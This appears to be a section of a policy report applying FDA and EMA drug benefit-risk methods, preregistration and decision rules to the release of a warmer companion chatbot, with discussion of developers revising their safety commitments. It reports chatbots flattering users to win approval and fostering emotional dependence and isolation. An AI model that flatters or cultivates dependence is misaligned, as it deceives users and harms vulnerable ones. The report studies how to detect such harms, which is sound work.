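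The next row covers current treatment options, including non-drug treatments. The FDA accepts more risk when patients have nothing else that works. The alternatives to a warm chatbot include friends, clubs, therapy, rival apps and the developer's existing version. A reviewer could reasonably favour the same chatbot for housebound older people and oppose it for first-year students, who have plenty of other people to talk to.

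In the benefit row, reviewers assess how good the trials were, how large the effect was and how long it lasted. They also look at how the effect varied between patients, because a drug with a modest average benefit may help a few people greatly. This matters for companion chatbots because some users say a chatbot saved their lives, while the average user may gain little.

The last of the four rows covers risk and risk management. Reviewers consider how severe and how likely each harm is, whether it is reversible, whether anyone can predict it, and how sure they are that the drug causes it. They then consider what could reduce the risk, such as a warning on the label, limits on who can get the drug, or further studies after approval. The FDA treats an untested safeguard as another source of uncertainty. By that standard, a developer that added break reminders could not assume that they would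 reduce dependence.

To reach the overall conclusion, reviewers consider whether the patients most at risk are also those most likely to benefit. They often are when a drug helps and harms through the same action, as when a blood thinner prevents clots but also causes bleeding. A chatbot's warmth may work like this, comforting users but making some of them dependent, though the developer may be able to find a level of warmth that comforts users with less risk of dependence.

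The FDA may be persuaded to approve a drug with serious risks if a lower dose is found that still works, or if patients can tell early on whether the drug is helping. Early feedback lets patients who don't benefit stop taking the drug, but it protects them only if stopping is easy and the harm doesn't take much longer to appear than the benefit. A chatbot's users can tell whether it comforts them, but dependence makes it hard to stop and takes much longer to appear than the comfort.

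### The European effects table

European law requires regulators to refuse a drug if its balance of benefits and risks is unfavourable or if the company has not adequately shown that it works, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Report CHMP working group benefit risk assessment models and methods*. The agency's committee on human medicines first describes the benefits and risks impartially, then judges how much each one matters and whether the benefits outweigh the risks, as the agency's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014) explains.

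For the description, the committee uses an effects table, a short list of the results that drive the decision. It tried the format on nine products in 2013 (the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project update work package 5* describes the pilot). The list includes favourable and unfavourable effects, each with a definition and a unit of measurement. Kouroumalis (2019), in *Benefit/Risk assessment*, gives an example for lenvatinib, a cancer drug. These are the two favourable effects:

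| Effect | Unit | Placebo (131 patients) | Lenvatinib (261 patients) | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time until the cancer grew or the patient died | Median months | 3.6 | 18.3 | Consistent and significant; hazard ratio 0.21 |
| Time until the patient died | Median months | No estimate yet | No estimate yet | Confounded by crossover; hazard ratio 0.80 |

The first hazard ratio means that at any given time, patients on lenvatinib were about a fifth as likely as those on placebo to get worse or die. The drug clearly held back the cancer, but whether it made people live longer was much less certain. The best estimate was a 20% lower risk of death, with a margin of error from 43% lower to 12% higher. Some patients who started on placebo later took lenvatinib, and this crossover made the comparison harder. The unfavourable effects, such as severe high blood pressure,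 are listed below these rows in the same format.

An effects table would improve on how developers now present their evidence. OpenAI's product staff have seen approval ratings, while its system cards report emotional reliance. An effects table would put both on one page, with a row for loneliness after a month and a note on how reliable each figure is. The FDA adds that such tables should include every important benefit and risk, and should make clear when several rows measure the same thing. For example, a product team that listed thumbs-up ratings, return visits and conversation length as three benefits would be counting users' liking for the product three times.

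### What explicit weights add

The committee can't read from an effects table how much high blood pressure is worth accepting for a year without tumour growth. One way to decide is to give each effect a weight. At a series of workshops, European assessors built models that did this for several drugs. The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project work package 3 report* explains that they set an upper and a lower limit for each effect so they could score very different effects on comparable scales.

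Suppose a developer compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one on two effects, comfort and dependence. The comfort scale runs from 0 to 10 points of relief after a chat, and the dependence scale runs from 1% of users becoming dependent (the worst score) to none (the best). These figures are invented.

| | Relief after a chat | Comfort score | Users who become dependent | Dependence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
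| Warm version | 8 points | 80 | 0.3% | 70 |
| Neutral version | 2 points | 20 | 0.1% | 90 |

With equal weights, the warm version wins by 75 to 55. If dependence counts four times as much as comfort, the neutral version wins by 76 to 72. The two versions tie when dependence counts three times as much. The staff can now argue about whether 1% of users becoming dependent is more than three times as bad as everyone losing 10 points of relief. Without the weights, they might have argued about whether the warm version was "worth it" and not noticed that they agreed on the facts.

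Weights are easy to misuse, though, because their meaning depends on the scales. If the developer had set the worst dependence score at 0.5% of users instead of 1%, the versions would tie when dependence counted 1.5 times as much as comfort. Someone who decided before seeing the scales that dependence should count twice as much as comfort would choose the warm version with the 1% scale and the neutral version with the 0.5% scale.

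Drug regulators mostly don't assign weights to benefits and risks. In 1998 an international council of medical organisations called it frustrating that there was "no defined and tested algorithm" for combining the two. Kouroumalis notes that more recent international guidance recommends no particular method and treats a descriptive approach as generally appropriate. The FDA calls its assessment inevitably subjective. It accepts calculations that combine benefits and risks, and thinks they can help with complex trade-offs, but it doesn't let the result determine the decision.

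They have good reasons for this. A single score can hide a weak input, and no calculation can make up for a trial that failed to measure an important harm. Numbers also tend to be missing when they are most needed. IMI PROTECT's *Challenging scenarios for structured benefit-risk assessment*, from a European research project on drug safety, warns that the more difficulties a decision presents, the harder it is to get reliable estimates of a drug's effects.

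But officials who don't state their weights still use them. If a committee rejects the warm version, it has decided that the extra dependence matters more than the lost comfort, but outsiders can't tell how much more. Two committees could read the same effects table, reach opposite decisions and both call their reasoning balanced. According to the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project work package 4 report*, the agency's procedure for assessors works with or without a numerical model. A developer could likewise make the judgment in words, but also state the weight at which it would have decided the other way.

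### When the measure improves but the patient does not

Weighing effects helps little if the table lists the wrong ones. Drug researchers often measure a surrogate because the outcome they care about is rare or slow to appear. They might measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks, or tumour growth instead of death.

The standard warning about surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Some people who survive a heart attack have irregular heartbeats, which signal a higher risk of sudden death. Doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats and reasonably expected this to save lives. But when researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, more of the patients who took the drugs died.

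The irregular heartbeats did predict death, but the mistake was to assume that anything that reduced them would also reduce deaths. A drug can act on the body in several ways, and a surrogate measures only one of them. If the drug does harm in another way, patients can get worse while the surrogate improves.

The FDA advises companies to measure directly how patients feel, function or survive, or else to use a surrogate whose relationship with the real outcome is well understood. This matters most when a drug may have serious risks, because an uncertain benefit can't justify much harm.

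User approval could mislead a developer in the same way. Correcting a chatbot's wrong answers may raise both approval and wellbeing, but flattery can raise approval without doing users any good, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

To find out whether approval is a good surrogate for wellbeing, a developer would have to measure both in the same trials, for many different product changes. Suppose three changes raised approval by 1, 2 and 4 points and life satisfaction by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 points. The developer could then have some confidence in using approval ratings to judge a fourth. If life satisfaction instead rose by 0.02 points, stayed the same and fell by 0.03, the change that raised approval the most would be the only harmful one.

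In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, early engagement predicted the later effects of warmth poorly. It could still be useful for predicting the effects of other changes, such as clearer explanations.

A surrogate outcome can also be valuable in itself. Cancer patients may value a year without tumour growth even if they don't live longer, just as lonely people may value a pleasant evening with a chatbot.

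### What the FDA's advisers wanted from a therapy chatbot

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts how it should judge chatbots that treat mental illness. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to its briefing paper for the meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

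The committee did not consider ordinary companion chatbots. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use, and the definition excludes products that only promote a healthy lifestyle and have no connection to a disease. The FDA has never reviewed most wellness apps. A company therefore needs evidence that its chatbot works if it sells it as a treatment for depression, but generally not if it sells a similar chatbot as a friend.

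The FDA asked its advisers to consider an imaginary case in which a doctor diagnoses an adult with major depression and prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, for use alone at home. The patient has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the advisers thought such a device could reach people who would otherwise go without help, especially in rural areas, but they worried about false or unsafe advice, missed signs of danger, overuse and dependence.

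The advisers wanted the company to do more than compare the chatbot with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while people with a new app may feel better partly because they expect to. The FDA notes that placebo responses are high in behavioural health studies. It prefers a control group that uses something as similar as possible but without the therapeutic element. For a warm chatbot, the best equivalent is an equally capable cold one, the comparison Kirk and colleagues made.

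They also wanted companies to measure how well patients function in daily life, not just their scores on a symptom questionnaire, and how often the device fails to detect a patient in danger. They cautioned that nobody understands very well how engagement with such a device relates to whether a patient gets better, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, told the meeting that insurers fear these tools will increase engagement without any clinical value. Insurers have a financial reason to care whether patients get better, because they pay for both the treatment and the patient's later care, while a chatbot company collects its subscription fee either way.

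The FDA then asked its advisers about selling the device without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, letting it diagnose and treat depression on its own, and letting it do so for several conditions linked to sadness. The advisers considered each case riskier than the one before. They were also very uncomfortable with children or adolescents using such a device without a clinician. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, describes some of the advisers as shocked and at times speechless.

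A companion chatbot resembles the riskiest of these cases in that anyone can use it for any kind of sadness, without a diagnosis or a clinician. But it doesn't offer a diagnosis or promise a cure, so its users have less reason to give up a treatment that works. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the committee that the line between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed, because a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at a company that makes a wellness chatbot, argued that well-designed products of this kind carry little risk and should not face overly prescriptive new rules. Hull's company would benefit from that policy, but Hull also made a fair point about unmet need, which several of the advisers shared.

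Speakers also disagreed about whether chatbots can treat mental illness. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College described a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot Jacobson's team had built from material written by experts. Patients' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved considerably. Another speaker, Brooke Trainum, said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could treat mental illness effectively. The two were probably applying different standards, since regulators usually want more than one promising trial.

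Even if Therabot works, a developer can learn little about companionship from its results. Staff monitored every message during the trial for safety, and Jacobson said that a good system should direct the patient's bond with it towards treatment and away from companionship. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients who had meant to see more people but whose attachment to an AI tool got in the way. He was giving a clinician's impressions, not a measured rate, but the developer of a warm chatbot needs to measure this same harm.

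The FDA has not yet turned the advice into rules. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until October 19. The paper does not propose a change of policy, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. One idea under consideration is to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

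That would suit software that changes every few weeks but would work badly for harms that are slow to appear and products that are painful to withdraw. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later. He also feared that companies would use the agency's approval to defend themselves against people they had harmed.

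### The framework for a warm chatbot

Suppose a developer fills in the FDA's rows for a version of its general-purpose chatbot that is warmer than the current one. "Measured" means a controlled study has addressed the question, "guessed" means there is some indirect evidence, and "unknown" means there is almost no evidence.

| Row | Question | Status | Answer so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | How many users are lonely? | Guessed | Developers can count emotional conversations, but some lonely people only ask about recipes |
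| Current options | What would users do without the warmer version? | Guessed | Most would use the current one; some might see friends or try a rival |
| Benefit | Do they feel less lonely after a chat? | Measured | Yes, after 15 minutes |
| Benefit | Are they less lonely after a month? | Measured | No detectable difference between warm and cold versions among ordinary adults |
| Benefit | Are people who want a companion less lonely after a year? | Unknown | No long randomised trial |
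| Risk | Do users become more attached? | Measured | Yes, over a month |
| Risk | How many become seriously dependent? | Guessed | OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for heightened attachment depends on the cut-off |
| Risk | How much worse are their lives as a result? | Unknown | No comparison with similar people who did not have the warm version |
| Risk | Does it cause or prevent deaths? | Unknown | Individual cases of both, but no rates |
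| Risk management | Do reminders and time limits work? | Guessed | A speaker at the FDA's meeting said people often ignore frequent alerts |

All the measurements cover a month or less. The developer therefore has good evidence about the chatbot's early effects but very little about its long-term effects, on which the release decision mostly depends.

A drug reviewer's decision would depend on what the developer claims. If the developer claimed that the warm version makes people less lonely, the reviewer would probably refuse approval, because the best trial found no lasting effect. The FDA requires substantial evidence that a drug does what its maker says, and patients' enthusiasm can't make up for a lack of it. If the developer claimed only that people feel better for an evening, it would have decent evidence, just as a painkiller's maker can show that the drug relieves a headache without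 showing that it prevents the next one. The reviewer would then weigh that relief against the risk of dependence, as with a sleeping pill.

A developer should therefore write down which benefit it is claiming before weighing that benefit against the risks. Otherwise, it can easily defend a launch by citing the strong evidence for short-term relief, then weigh the risks against the much larger benefit of a less lonely life.

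### A calculation in WELLBYs

The framework doesn't combine the rows, but a rough calculation can help show which unknowns matter most. The calculation needs a common unit, and one option is the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year. If 50 people each become 0.2 points more satisfied for a year, they gain 10 WELLBYs in total.

All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a million people use the warm chatbot. It comforts 100,000 lonely users, who each gain 0.2 points for a year, a total of 20,000 WELLBYs. Another 1,500 users become seriously dependent, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate. To cancel the gain, each of them would have to lose 13.3 points that year, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. Even if all 1,500 fell from perfect satisfaction to the lowest possible score, there would still be a net gain of 5,000 WELLBYs.

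If the comforted users gain only 0.02 points each, the total gain is 2,000 WELLBYs, and a loss of 1.3 points for each dependent user would cancel it. A loss that large is easy to believe for someone who has stopped seeing friends.

Now suppose the gain is 0.2 points after all, but the chatbot also leads 100,000 heavy users to see slightly less of other people and lose 0.2 points each. Their losses total 20,000 points, which cancels the whole gain before the developer counts any harm to seriously dependent users.

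The developer can vary each input over a range that seems plausible and see how far the total moves:

| Unknown | Illustrative range | Effect on the total, in WELLBYs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain for each of 100,000 comforted users | 0.02 to 0.2 points | 18,000 |
| Loss for each of 1,500 dependent users | 0.5 to 3 points | 3,750 |
| Number of dependent users, if each loses 2 points | 1,500 to 6,000 | 9,000 |
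| Loss for each of 100,000 heavy users | 0 to 0.2 points | 20,000 |

With these ranges, the result depends mainly on small changes in large groups. The effect on heavy users matters most to the total, and the severity of the worst cases, the subject of lawsuits and news reports, matters least. People are also least likely to notice the effect on heavy users. Someone who loses 0.2 points of life satisfaction doesn't write to a newspaper or appear in a count of alarming conversations, and a test of the chatbot's replies might not detect the loss either.

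A gain of 0.2 points in life satisfaction is a tenth of a standard deviation, if the standard deviation is about 2 points. Kirk and colleagues' trial ruled out average effects much larger than that on emotional and social health, though people who want a companion might gain more.

The benefit can also be estimated from the widower's relief in the evening. If he feels one point better during two of his 16 waking hours, his average for the day rises by 0.125 points. That would count as 0.125 WELLBYs over a year only if his rating of his life as a whole rose by the same amount. His rating might not rise at all, because people rating their lives also consider their health, money and families.

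The calculation also helps with designing a trial. Averaged over the million users, a gain of 0.2 points for a tenth of them is only 0.02 points each. The developer would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. If it enrolled only lonely people who wanted a companion, the gain to detect would be the full 0.2 points, and it would need about 1,600 in each group. A trial of about the same size could test the effect on heavy users, for example by setting a daily limit for a random half of those willing to accept one, as long as the limit changed their life satisfaction by 0.2 points.

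### What the total hides

A WELLBY calculation that covers a single year leaves out most of the loss from a death. Suppose someone with a life satisfaction of 7 would have lived another 40 years. If being dead counts as zero, that person's death loses 280 WELLBYs. About 71 such deaths would cancel the larger gain of 20,000, and about seven would cancel the smaller gain of 2,000. Some analysts would say that a life stops being worth living somewhat above zero. If that point is 2, each death loses 200 WELLBYs, and 100 deaths would cancel the larger gain.

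The developer would probably never detect seven extra deaths, or seven lives saved, among a million users. Suppose 140 of them would have killed themselves in a given year anyway. If the developer compared them with a million similar people who did not have the chatbot, chance alone would produce a difference of 17 or more deaths about a third of the time. For the smaller gain, an effect too rare to measure, whether lives lost or saved, could therefore determine whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

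Many people would also not accept 70 deaths in exchange for making 100,000 people slightly more content, even if the totals were equal. Someone who holds that view can still use WELLBYs for the milder effects, but should treat deaths separately, perhaps with a limit on deaths that applies however much comfort the chatbot provides.

Children also need to be assessed separately. The FDA's advisers wanted much stronger evidence for them than for adults, citing their developing brains, their varying maturity and the known harms of excessive digital engagement. A one-year total would miss the most important harm, which could last for years. If 20,000 of the million users were teenagers who made fewer friends because of the chatbot, and each was 0.1 points less satisfied for the next ten years, they would lose 20,000 WELLBYs, as much as the comforted adults gained. Teenagers are also less able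 than adults to judge such a risk, so their choice to use the chatbot does less to justify that risk.

The total also gives a point the same weight whoever gains or loses it, so a one-point loss for someone who rates life at 3 cancels out a one-point gain for someone at 8. If the chatbot mainly harms people who were already miserable and mainly benefits people who were doing well, the developer may think the launch unfair even if the total is positive.

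The decision also depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which users will be harmed. If nobody can, every new user faces the same gamble. In the illustrative case, that is a 10% chance of gaining 0.2 points and a 0.15% chance of becoming dependent. If dependence means a loss of 2 points, the average gain is 0.017 points, and a sensible adult might take the gamble. But if the developer can tell that people who form intense attachments will do badly, it would be knowingly making their lives worse for the benefit of others unless it gave them a more neutral version.

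Patients who take a drug bear its risks in the hope of its benefits. But a chatbot can also affect people who never use it, like the widower's daughter, who misses getting his calls. The FDA usually looks at the patients who would take a drug, but for some drugs, such as opioid painkillers, it also considers the risk that other people will obtain and misuse them.

The FDA sometimes refuses to approve a drug that some patients want and might do well on. It gives the example of a drug with modest or highly variable benefits and serious, irreversible harms that are hard to predict. If the FDA can identify the patients who are likely to benefit, it can approve the drug for them alone. A developer could similarly restrict a warm chatbot to lonely adults who ask for it, if a trial showed that it helped them. If the FDA can't identify those patients and expects the drug to do more harm than good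 overall, it refuses approval, even if some patients are willing to take the risk.

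## Does fixing the rule in advance limit motivated reasoning?

Staff who want to launch a warm chatbot could fill in the FDA's table truthfully and still read every uncertain row in favour of launching. This is harder if they decide, before any results arrive, which result would stop the launch. Experiments suggest that committing in advance reduces bias, though the participants were judging other people's research and had no product to sell. A developer can still write a rule that its product is bound to pass, or abandon a strict rule once obeying it becomes expensive.

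### How people reach the conclusion they want

People usually can't believe something just because they want to. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that they look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they find one. But their search for a justification is biased. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember more past successes than failures, and may construct a theory about why their personality suits academic work. These memories can all be accurate, but the person doesn't notice that they also know things that support the opposite conclusion.

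A product manager who favors a warm chatbot may remember the genuine, grateful messages from lonely users and forget the worried ones. If a large trial found that the chatbot had tripled the number of dependent users, the manager would probably have to accept the result.

People have more freedom to reach the conclusion they want when the evidence is vague. Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, distinguishes the factors people think they should consider from those they would like to consider but know they shouldn't. In two studies, the improper factors influenced judgments more when the proper ones were ambiguous. Snyder and colleagues (1979) provide an earlier example. People deciding whether to watch a film with someone who had a disability avoided that person more often when they could present the choice as a preference about films.

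Revenue is an improper reason for concluding that a product is good for its users, but when effects are diffuse, a team can easily find proper reasons for the conclusion it already wants. In the earlier example, a warmer version raises the share of attached users from 0.15% to 0.18%. A team that wants to launch can call the rise tiny, call the cut-off arbitrary, or say that attachment isn't the same as harm, while a team that wants to cancel can say the change creates 240,000 new victims. All of these claims are defensible. Either team would find it much harder to argue for its preferred conclusion when a model scores above a written threshold on a virology test.

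Vague evidence also gives staff some freedom in what they tell their managers. *Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) found in four experiments that people's motives affect how they pass on uncertain information that only they hold. A researcher who puts the chance of serious harm at 30% could tell a launch meeting that harm is "unlikely", and a colleague who wants a delay could call the same 30% "a serious possibility", without either of them lying. If the company asked for the number, both would have to say 30%.

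People also adjust how much weight they give each factor. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which participants favoured candidates partly because of their race or gender. Participants justified their choices by inflating the importance of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which made them appear unbiased to others and to themselves. A launch team could do the same by deciding that comfort matters most after learning that the warm version does better on comfort.

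### Committing to a standard before seeing the results

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether wishes cause this bias. Someone may accept a welcome conclusion because it fits what they already believed, and would have accepted an unwelcome one just as readily if they had expected it.

To separate wishes from beliefs, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied future parents who thought home care was better for children but planned to use day care. They read about supposed scientific studies that used either random assignment or statistical matching. They favoured whichever method made day care look no worse than home care, so their wishes seem to have overridden their beliefs.

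Ebersole (2019) ran a much larger version that also included people who already had children. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned what the studies had found. They did not show the bias seen in the other participants, who rated a study's method as less valid when its findings contradicted their beliefs.

However, a later analysis of Ebersole's data did not confirm that wishes override beliefs. Parents who believed in home care but used day care judged the studies by their beliefs rather than their wishes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that commitment limits the influence of prior beliefs. It can't show whether commitment also limits the influence of wishes, because wishes had no detectable influence on the parents' judgments.

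For a developer, it may not matter much whether a misreading comes from sincere belief or commercial interest. An engineer who believes that a model's warmth helps lonely people can misread a trial as badly as an executive who is thinking about subscriptions, and a team that builds AI companions probably has more such believers than most teams. Both the engineer and the executive can state before the trial which evidence they will trust.

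The timing of a commitment matters. Kunda describes experiments by Tetlock in which some participants were told they would have to justify their judgments to others. In a simulated murder trial, the order of the evidence swayed these participants less, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Being told afterwards, though still before giving their verdict, made no difference. A manager who asks for a defense of a launch once the A/B results are in can still overrule the team, but has probably missed the chance to get the team to read the results more carefully.

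Expecting to justify a decision can also make it worse. Kunda cites another experiment in which people who expected to explain their predictions were more likely to let irrelevant details soften them. A launch team under scrutiny might produce 30 statistics instead of three, and a strong sign of dependence could look like one mildly worrying number among many harmless ones. It helps to limit the decision to a few measures, as well as to name them early.

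Researchers call a public commitment of this kind preregistration. They record the main outcome and the planned analysis before they collect the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the published result. Choosing one measure in advance reduces the chance of a false finding. If a new version has no effect and the developer examines 20 unrelated measures of wellbeing, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" improvement by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is about 40%, compared with 2.5% for a single measure chosen beforehand. Checking a single measure repeatedly causes a similar problem. A developer that looks at its results ten times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as they are significant raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 19%.

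It is hard to say how much preregistration itself improves research, because careful researchers may be more likely to preregister and may also use larger samples. In the day care experiments, for example, the later result differed from the original, but the later sample was also much larger and included actual parents. The researchers who used Ebersole's data to compare wishes with beliefs registered their plan only after the data existed, which is a weaker safeguard than registering before data collection.

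### A rule for releasing the warm chatbot

A developer could write a similar plan before testing the warm chatbot. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that organisations changing an AI agent declare their decision rule, a limit on harm and a minimum level of success before judging the evidence. The numbers here are invented.

| What to fix | Example | What it prevents later |
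| --- | --- | --- |
| Main outcomes | Loneliness after six months; share of users who have tried to cut down and failed | Choosing whichever of 20 measures improved |
| Comparison | The current version, with users assigned at random | Comparing the warm version with no chatbot |
| Smallest worthwhile benefit | Loneliness falls by at least 0.05 standard deviations | Calling any improvement enough |
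| Limit on harm | The trial must rule out a rise of more than 0.2 percentage points in failed attempts to cut down | Dismissing a rise because it isn't significant |
| Stopping value | The trial ends if a monthly check finds a rise of 1 point | Continuing in the hope that the figures will improve |
| Unclear result | No general launch; one extension of the trial | Treating doubt as permission |
| Review date | Twelve months after launch, when the warm tone becomes optional unless the evidence supports keeping it as the default | Never looking again |

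The row for unclear results may matter most, because diffuse effects often produce them. Suppose 1% of users of the current version have tried to cut down and failed, compared with 1.1% of users of the warm version. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error around that difference would run from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 0.4. Given this result, a team that launches unless it finds a significant increase in harm would launch, while a team that launches only if it can rule out a rise of more than 0.2 points would not, even if the two teams agreed about what the data meant.

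With 100,000 people in each group, the margin would run from about 0.01 to 0.19 points. The increase would now be significant, but the trial would also rule out a rise above the limit. The team that had been willing to launch would now hold back, and the other team would go ahead. A developer should choose between these standards before it knows which one its product will meet. OpenAI in effect used the more permissive standard in August 2026, when it called two models comparable because a drop in the emotional reliance score was not significant.

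Setting the review date early also helps because withdrawal gets harder with time. A year after launch, the warm chatbot will have users who would grieve for it and revenue that managers would not want to lose. If the developer has already written down which result would make it reduce the chatbot's warmth, staff who want that change won't have to win the whole argument again. The developer can also tell users about the review when they sign up.

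### Writing a rule the product will pass

Committing to a rule in advance limits what people can do after they see the results, but it does much less to prevent bias in the rule itself. A developer that had read the loneliness research could promise to launch only if lonely people feel better after 15 minutes with the warm version than with the cold one. It could also promise to test for harm by checking whether users had become dependent within a week. It could publish this plan, follow it exactly and still launch a product that isolates people over two years.

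A developer could also run a private pilot, see which measures look good and register only those, or register four trials and report only one. In either case, someone reading the announcement would see a prediction that came true.

A developer can check a rule by calculating how often a harmful product would pass it. Suppose the warm version of a model doubles the share of users who become seriously dependent, from 0.15% to 0.3%. In a trial with 500 people in each group, the developer should expect one or two cases among users of the warm version and about one, or none, among the others. The developer could hardly ever tell such a product from a safe one, so the rule would offer little protection even if it had been fixed in advance.

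A developer could also test the rule on its past releases. Any rule based on ratings and return visits would have allowed the flattering GPT-4o update, so OpenAI already knows that such a rule is inadequate. A rule that fails this test shouldn't be trusted with new releases, although the test catches only the kinds of mistake the company has made before.

Writing one rule for many releases also helps. The people who want a warmer chatbot this year may want a cheaper, more businesslike one next year. If they must set a single standard of evidence for changes in either direction, they can't easily tailor it to the current product. Under such a rule, a company facing lawsuits would also have to show that making its chatbot colder did not deprive users of too much comfort.

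A trial might reveal effects that the plan didn't anticipate. If people stayed up until three in the morning with the warm version, it would be foolish to ignore this just because nobody had listed sleep as an outcome. The developer can allow exceptions to the rule but require whoever makes one to write down the date and the reason, and to report what the original rule would have decided, so that readers can judge the exception for themselves.

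### When developers changed their own rules

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and it now relies more on risk reports and published safety goals. As described earlier, it argued that it would be dangerous for one careful company to stop alone. An employee who had helped design such policies and then rewrite Anthropic's gave further reasons.

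One reason was that tests had not produced the clear results the policy needed. In May 2025 Anthropic had activated stricter protections against help with chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Another reason was that the next level seemed to require protection against government-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach that level within two years, and the employee saw no way to have the security ready by then without halting or nearly halting development.

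The employee also thought that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. If calling a model dangerous means that the company must stop, staff have a strong motive to find that it isn't dangerous. This is a serious objection to any strict rule, because the motive is strongest just below the threshold, where a small change in a measurement has a large consequence. A developer can weaken the motive by using several smaller steps. For the warm chatbot, it might make the warm tone optional after a rise of 0.1 points in failed attempts to cut down, close it to new users after a rise of 0.2, and withdraw it only after a rise of 0.5. Removing the consequence altogether also removes the motive, but then an honest finding of high risk need not change what the company does.

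Critics of the change said that the promise to pause had been central to the policy. Some recalled employees telling them that it bound the company, and one said that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that a company hasn't really made a promise if it can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. The employee replied that a new kind of policy was always likely to change a lot. Early proposals for such policies had also let a company continue development if its rivals were racing ahead, as long as it admitted to its staff, its board and the authorities that this was no longer safe. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and used a similar exception if necessary. The employee considered this a reasonable alternative but leaned against it.

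Asking when the company first knew each of its reasons helps show whether it was learning or doing what was convenient. Anthropic discovered that the weapons tests were ambiguous when it tried to apply its policy, and that would have been a reason to revise the thresholds whether or not the revision saved money. The danger of being the only developer to stop was already familiar in 2023, when these policies were a new idea, so it can't count as a discovery, although Anthropic could fairly say that governments had since done less than it had hoped. The cost of the next level became clearer as that level came closer, but a commitment is supposed to hold despite that kind of new information.

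The timing is also mixed evidence of motivated reasoning. Anthropic made the change before it had concluded that any model required a pause, so it was not protecting a particular product. But its leaders could already see that a pause might be a year or two away.

As described earlier, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, on conditions that include a public announcement. Because OpenAI wrote this exception in advance, it is easier to check than a new policy. Outsiders can ask whether the rival's system exists and whether OpenAI announced the change. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise "meaningfully", so it has the kind of latitude that Hsee studied. The clause would also be useless for companionship, because rivals already sell warm chatbots and the exception would apply from the first day.

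Until May 2025, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block launches. It then released a sycophantic update after giving good test results more weight than its testers' unease. In response, it promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test models early, and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as big ones. OpenAI probably didn't make its rule stricter for convenience, since the change followed an embarrassing failure and made future launches harder.

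The promise is weak because hardly any launch could clearly break it. OpenAI did not say how serious a concern must be, how many testers must share it, or who has to answer them. In November 2025 and August 2026, it released models that had scored somewhat worse on emotional reliance in tests using prepared or simulated conversations. Perhaps the declines were too small to matter, but the promise includes no standard for judging that.

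OpenAI had good reason to leave room for judgment. It had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so strict limits on the harms it measured would still have let the update through. A company that can't set a numerical limit for a harm can still commit to a procedure in advance. It could decide, for example, that if two of five testers, working separately, object to a model's manner, the launch waits a week and the person who approves it must answer the objections in writing. OpenAI might still have released the update under this rule, but the person approving it would have had to explain why the testers were wrong.

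A company gains most from loosening a safety rule when its product is about to fail it, so revisions made at that point deserve the most suspicion. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, as its models approached the highest thresholds. The existing framework still had an effect a month later, when OpenAI accepted that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

Companies could make such changes easier to judge by reporting what the old rule would have required of the products they are about to release, and by applying the new rule only to later products. If a developer really has learned that its old rule was badly designed, the delay leaves it with just one inconvenient decision. A developer that needs the new rule immediately should have to explain why.

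### Scoring each factor before the overall judgment

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend a related safeguard for major business decisions. The decision-makers choose the important factors in advance, assess each one on its own evidence, and only then discuss the decision as a whole. They still make the final choice by judgment rather than by a formula.

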